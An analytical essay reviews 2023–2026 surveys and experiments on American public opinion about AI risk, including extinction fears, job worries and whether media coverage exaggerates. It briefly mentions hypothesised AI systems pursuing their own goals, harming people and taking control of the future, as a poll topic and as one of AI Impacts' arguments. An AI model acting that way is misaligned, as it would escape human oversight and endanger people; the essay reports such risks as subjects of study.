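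Personal use of AI seems to go with less pessimism about it. In surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in June and July 2026, 29% of heavy users expected AI to affect the country negatively, compared with 54% of people who hadn't used it in the past month. Heavy users were also more likely to have heard at least a moderate amount about AI (91% against 53%). But adults under 30 had heard more about AI than people aged 65 and over (89% against 69%) and were more pessimistic (47% against 30%). Whether hearing more about AI goes with more or less pessimism therefore depends on which groups are compared.

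The center also interviewed 1,241 people in both early and mid 2026. Over those four months, the share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country changed by −1.4 points (95% interval −5.1 to 2.3), which is compatible with no change. Opposition to new data centers in their area rose by 12.5 points among the same people. This suggests that opinion on a specific local question can change quickly even when general expectations about AI stay about the same.

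Concern about AI causing human extinction is more politically divided than it used to be. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares a 2023 poll with a more recent one. Concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. A general increase in alarming coverage should have affected both groups unless they were following different news or trusting different people. President Trump has dismissed warnings about extinction, so conservatives may be following his lead and liberals may be reacting against him.

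### The warnings of September 2026

A burst of extinction warnings in September 2026 offers another test of whether public opinion follows the news. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then published an essay urging American AI companies to slow down together, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea.

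The firm Public First polled 2,064 adults for Politico from September 13 to 15. According to the Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. About half thought that AI leaders who give such warnings believe them, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

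Landymore concludes that the public is "buying what AI leaders are saying". The poll took place only after the warnings, so it can't show that they changed anyone's mind. The 63% total also doesn't mean that concern about extinction had risen from YouGov's 45% in the spring, because someone who sees a moderate risk may tell YouGov that they are "not very concerned", particularly if they think the danger is far off.

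Other polls that month found widespread worry. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry AI models will act on their own to harm people. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious.

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, about the same share as in March. The September warnings don't seem to have made Americans noticeably more pessimistic about AI in their own lives, whatever their effect on concern about extinction.

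## Experiments, and whether coverage exaggerates or informs

Unlike the September polls, experiments can show what people would have answered if they had never read the warnings, at least for a short text and the few minutes after reading it.

The clearest evidence that an article can make people more negative about AI comes from an experiment in which Palm and colleagues surveyed 3,165 American adults in May 2024. The control group of 1,330 read only a one-sentence definition of AI. Another 877 people also read a 405-word mock news article about AI's risks, and 829 read one of similar length about its benefits. Both articles covered the same subjects, including jobs, health care, public safety and education.

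The article about risks lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on these areas by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale, while the article about benefits raised them by 0.40. The article about risks also had the larger effect on support for developing AI further, lowering it by 0.67 points, while the other article raised it by 0.24. These effects are much larger than the one found in an earlier experiment that Palm and colleagues cite, in which a one-sentence warning that AI could "spell the end of humanity" lowered support for AI from 58% to 55%.

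Palm and colleagues ended the survey for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article. The control group had no article, so the people left in the other two groups may have been more patient than those in the control group. The results also describe people who paid attention, and readers of ordinary news often don't.

### Headlines about catastrophe

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested headlines about a separate worry, extinction, in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 people in the United Kingdom. Participants saw five headlines with their opening lines. Depending on the group, all five were about catastrophe, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or benefits. A control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times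 so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point version, the rise was 0.31, which is proportionally smaller and was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

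Someone can become more convinced that AI could end humanity without worrying more that it will. Hoes and Gilardi acknowledge that their capability question may mix up how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be. They also asked how likely catastrophic outcomes were within ten years, but their main text doesn't report whether the catastrophe headlines changed those answers. The University of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, slightly overstates the data when it says the texts "amplified fears".

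Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that Nature's editors had complained in 2023 of "fearmongering narratives about existential risks". Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent distraction. In their second experiment, people who read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference was borderline after correction and did not appear in the larger third experiment. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that these findings leave open whether extinction warnings draw funding and regulators' attention away from present harms.

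### Calm and balanced texts

If coverage raised concern only by exaggerating, balanced texts should not raise it. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. Each of three groups read a different statement from a fictitious politician: that automation and AI would create jobs, that they would destroy jobs, or that the future was uncertain and could bring both. The researchers then asked whether politicians should intervene, and why.

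| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Mentioned job losses |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −2.9 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | +5.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | +12.1 points |

The changes are relative to a control group that read no statement. The balanced text had nearly half the effect of the pessimistic one on mentions of job losses. People can mention job losses as an argument without worrying about them, but this is still some evidence that balanced coverage would leave people less calm than no coverage.

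In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) gave short texts from science and news sites to 1,491 respondents from a nationally representative American panel. One group read about AI: language models such as GPT-4, an algorithm that detects cervical cancer, and chatbots that act as romantic companions. The other group read about research on how babies learn language, a possible ovarian cancer treatment, and the brain chemistry of love.

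Trust in the AI developments was lower by 0.75 standard deviations for language, 0.23 for medicine and 1.22 for dating. The researchers also asked whether each text made people feel afraid, so this is one of the few studies to measure fear itself. Differences in fear accounted for about 0.12 standard deviations of the gap in language and in dating, but almost none in medicine.

Nikolova and Angrisani write that reading about AI "decreases trust". Their design can't show this, because both groups read news and neither reported its trust beforehand, so the AI group may have distrusted AI just as much before reading. The paired texts also differ in other ways. For example, trusting a chatbot as a romantic partner requires much more than trusting a finding about the brain. The medical texts are the most comparable, and they produced the smallest gap in trust.

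Counterarguments may matter more for extinction. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by the research group AI Impacts, describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated again. One argument, as AI Impacts summarizes it, is that people will build highly capable systems that pursue their own goals, will fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and will lose control of the future to those systems.

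In the first poll, each argument came with counterarguments. Afterwards, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 kept them the same. In the main poll of 500 people, which left out the counterarguments, 20% raised their estimates and 15% lowered them, and the average estimate rose by only about 1.3%.

This is weak evidence, because it compares separate polls, and the one with counterarguments had 40 people. The answers were also noisy. As a check, the researchers included a fake argument, which was only that AI might contribute a lot to making music, and participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments.

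### One reading and months of news

All these researchers measured reactions in the same session as the reading, and none reports following up with participants weeks later. The effects can't simply add up. If each alarming article permanently lowered expectations by 0.8 points, eight articles would take a reader from the top of a seven-point scale to the bottom. So either most of the effect fades, other stories cancel it out, or later articles move people less than the first few did.

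The last possibility would make experiments understate the effect of news coverage. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) found that media attention to AI rose tenfold in the six months after ChatGPT's launch. People who joined a control group in 2024 had already lived through that increase, so the experiments measured the effect of one more article on people who had probably seen dozens. If the effect fades, the experiments overstate it instead.

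### A talk at Harvard

A longer and more demanding form of exposure seems to have changed people's views more. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard. The moderator, Greg Kestin, then raised counterarguments in a 35-minute conversation with him, and then the audience asked questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) matched the before-and-after survey answers of 89 people.

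Respondents chose from seven ranges to estimate the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people chose the same range both times. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which exaggerates the change because the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of another.

There was no control group, and some people may have given higher answers because a speaker had just argued for them. The audience had also chosen to attend. Its starting median was 50%, compared with 11% in the AI Impacts polls, though the Harvard question included the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

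Of the 15 attendees who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. These results are consistent with newcomers learning something, but they may also be easier for a confident speaker to persuade.

### Who gets the blame

Samuel and colleagues blame alarmist journalism for public fear of AI. According to Rutgers Bloustein School's *Samuel and Colleagues Examine the Rise of AI Phobia* (2025), they used software to classify nearly 70,000 headlines about AI and found a steady presence of fearful language. They conclude that portraying AI as dangerous has "a profound impact on public perception". But the abstract mentions no survey of readers, so they are assuming this impact from earlier literature. Fearful language also doesn't show that the coverage exaggerates,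 since fearful headlines can be accurate.

Samuel and colleagues also have a stake in public opinion, since they argue that public resistance harms AI as a science. Jensen Huang has a much larger stake, because Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies need. In January 2026 he complained that "very well-respected people" had spread a "doomer narrative". TechSpot quotes him as saying that 90% of the messaging is about pessimism and the end of the world, but gives no source for the figure. He also called the intentions of companies that ask for more regulation "deeply conflicted", a fair criticism that also applies to Nvidia.

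Huang mainly complains about the people giving the warnings, many of whom run AI companies. Axios reported in March 2026 that Dario Amodei of Anthropic had warned of huge losses of white-collar jobs, and that Alex Karp of the software company Palantir had predicted AI would reduce the economic and political power of highly educated voters. The Star's *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much*, a reprinted New York Times report, adds that when the talk-show host Jimmy Fallon asked Bill Gates whether we would still need humans, Gates answered, "Not for most things." On this view, the news mostly passes on what people inside the industry say.

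This account suits news organizations because it makes someone else responsible for the alarm. The New York Times is also suing OpenAI and Microsoft, as it discloses in its report. The executives have their own motives. Axios points out that presenting AI as immensely powerful helps companies raise money, and that Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026. It also acknowledges that the warnings could be honest.

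Coverage can relay real warnings and still be sensational, because someone chooses which warnings to relay. In *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, Ma (2026) reports that Amodei says his essays give equal weight to risks and benefits, but that people making social media clips select his gloomiest statements to get clicks. If he is right, the clips could create a wrong overall impression even if each one is accurate.

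It is also unclear how much expert authority frightens people. In the AI Impacts polls, the argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates. One reader suggested that this was because the argument mentioned a 5% chance of extinction, which was lower than many participants' own estimates.

Amodei himself thinks the main cause is distrust that goes back decades, rather than journalists or executives. In an August 2026 post, which Willison (2026) reproduces, he called the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust". He thinks people suspect companies and governments of finding new ways to exploit them, and that only real benefits such as curing cancer will change that. This view is convenient for him because he has been accused of frightening the public. Ma notes that he had recently softened his predictions about jobs as Anthropic headed for a stock market listing.

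A reply in Fortune (2026) compared Amodei to an airline advertising its safety, which only reminds passengers of crashes. The analogy doesn't show that his warnings had that effect.

Some evidence supports the emphasis on trust and jobs. Leodex's *Anthropic Survey* reports that 15% of Americans trust AI companies to make decisions about the technology, compared with 43% who trust independent experts, and that job loss was the most common fear, at 64%. Anthropic commissioned that survey, but other studies had similar results. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes an October 2026 survey in which more than 7,300 adults gave AI an overall sentiment score of 42 out of 100, and people expected it to help the economy but not jobs. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize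 people, while extinction had the least.

Although distrust that goes back decades may help explain why concern about AI in daily life is high, it can't by itself explain why that concern jumped by 14 points in eight months. Fear for jobs also depends partly on what people read, since a single pessimistic statement raised mentions of job losses by 12 points in Battiston and colleagues' experiment. Distrust may instead determine which stories people believe.

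### Is the concern out of proportion?

If concern came from ignorance, correct information should reduce it. None of these researchers tested this directly by correcting people's factual mistakes about AI and then measuring their worry. Such mistakes were common in Battiston and colleagues' control group, where only 24% knew that language models work by prediction and most people overestimated how many industrial robots their country had.

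The indirect evidence is mixed, and the effect of information probably depends on its content. Information about benefits made people more positive in Palm and colleagues' experiment, and counterarguments seem to have lowered estimates of extinction risk. But the balanced statement about jobs raised concern, and so did the two-sided event at Harvard. *The More People Learn About AI, the More They Want It Out* (Wilkins, 2026) describes familiarity with AI and negative feeling rising together, but this doesn't show that one caused the other.

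In August 2023, 83% of Americans in the television study were concerned that AI could spread misinformation during the 2024 presidential campaign, and the election partly tested that worry. AI did spread some, as the New Hampshire calls show, but AI fakes do not seem to have dominated. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation about elections, politics and social topics that its fact-checkers rated during the major elections of 2024. Meta has an interest in a low figure, and fact-checkers only count what they find. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 election deepfakes from around the world that year and found no intent to deceive in half of them.

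Anyone who expected many fakes was probably wrong. But the survey asked whether people were concerned about a possibility, not how many fakes they expected, so "somewhat concerned" was a reasonable answer. The warnings may also have helped by making platforms and voters more careful.

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that the public had expected too little, which suggests that the news had not oversold AI. The public and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it by less. Todd had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was more optimistic than most forecasts, but the score had reached 94% by September.

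Todd argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, so this conclusion supports his position, but he counts his own forecasts among those that were too slow.

People who underestimate AI's abilities may or may not be too afraid of it, because harm also depends on what AI systems do with those abilities, who uses the systems and how well safeguards work. Someone could badly underestimate AI's progress in mathematics and still overestimate the chance that it will kill everyone. Abilities can also grow well before their effects appear. Todd notes that AI has not yet had large effects on employment, even though its abilities grew faster than expected. In Battiston and colleagues' control group, 66% predicted that AI would reduce jobs. That prediction had no deadline, so it may still come true.

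There is no agreed estimate of extinction risk to compare with public concern. Kestin and Soares cite a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% and an average of 16.2%. The average is much higher because some researchers gave very high numbers. These estimates are personal judgments, because there are no past cases to count.

Experts also disagree about which AI risks matter most and where the current approach will lead. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), one expert said the biggest risk was people dismissing catastrophe as impossible, while another said the current approach would not lead to general AI at all. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to pick the three kinds of AI risk that worried them most over five years. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8%.

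The public's median answer in the AI Impacts polls was 11%, compared with the researchers' 5%, but this doesn't show that the public is twice as afraid as it should be. The AI Impacts question assumed that humanity would develop very advanced AI, and people gave substantially lower answers when they clicked on ranges than when they typed a number or used a slider. Most polls don't ask for a probability, and people who agree on the probability can still report different levels of concern.
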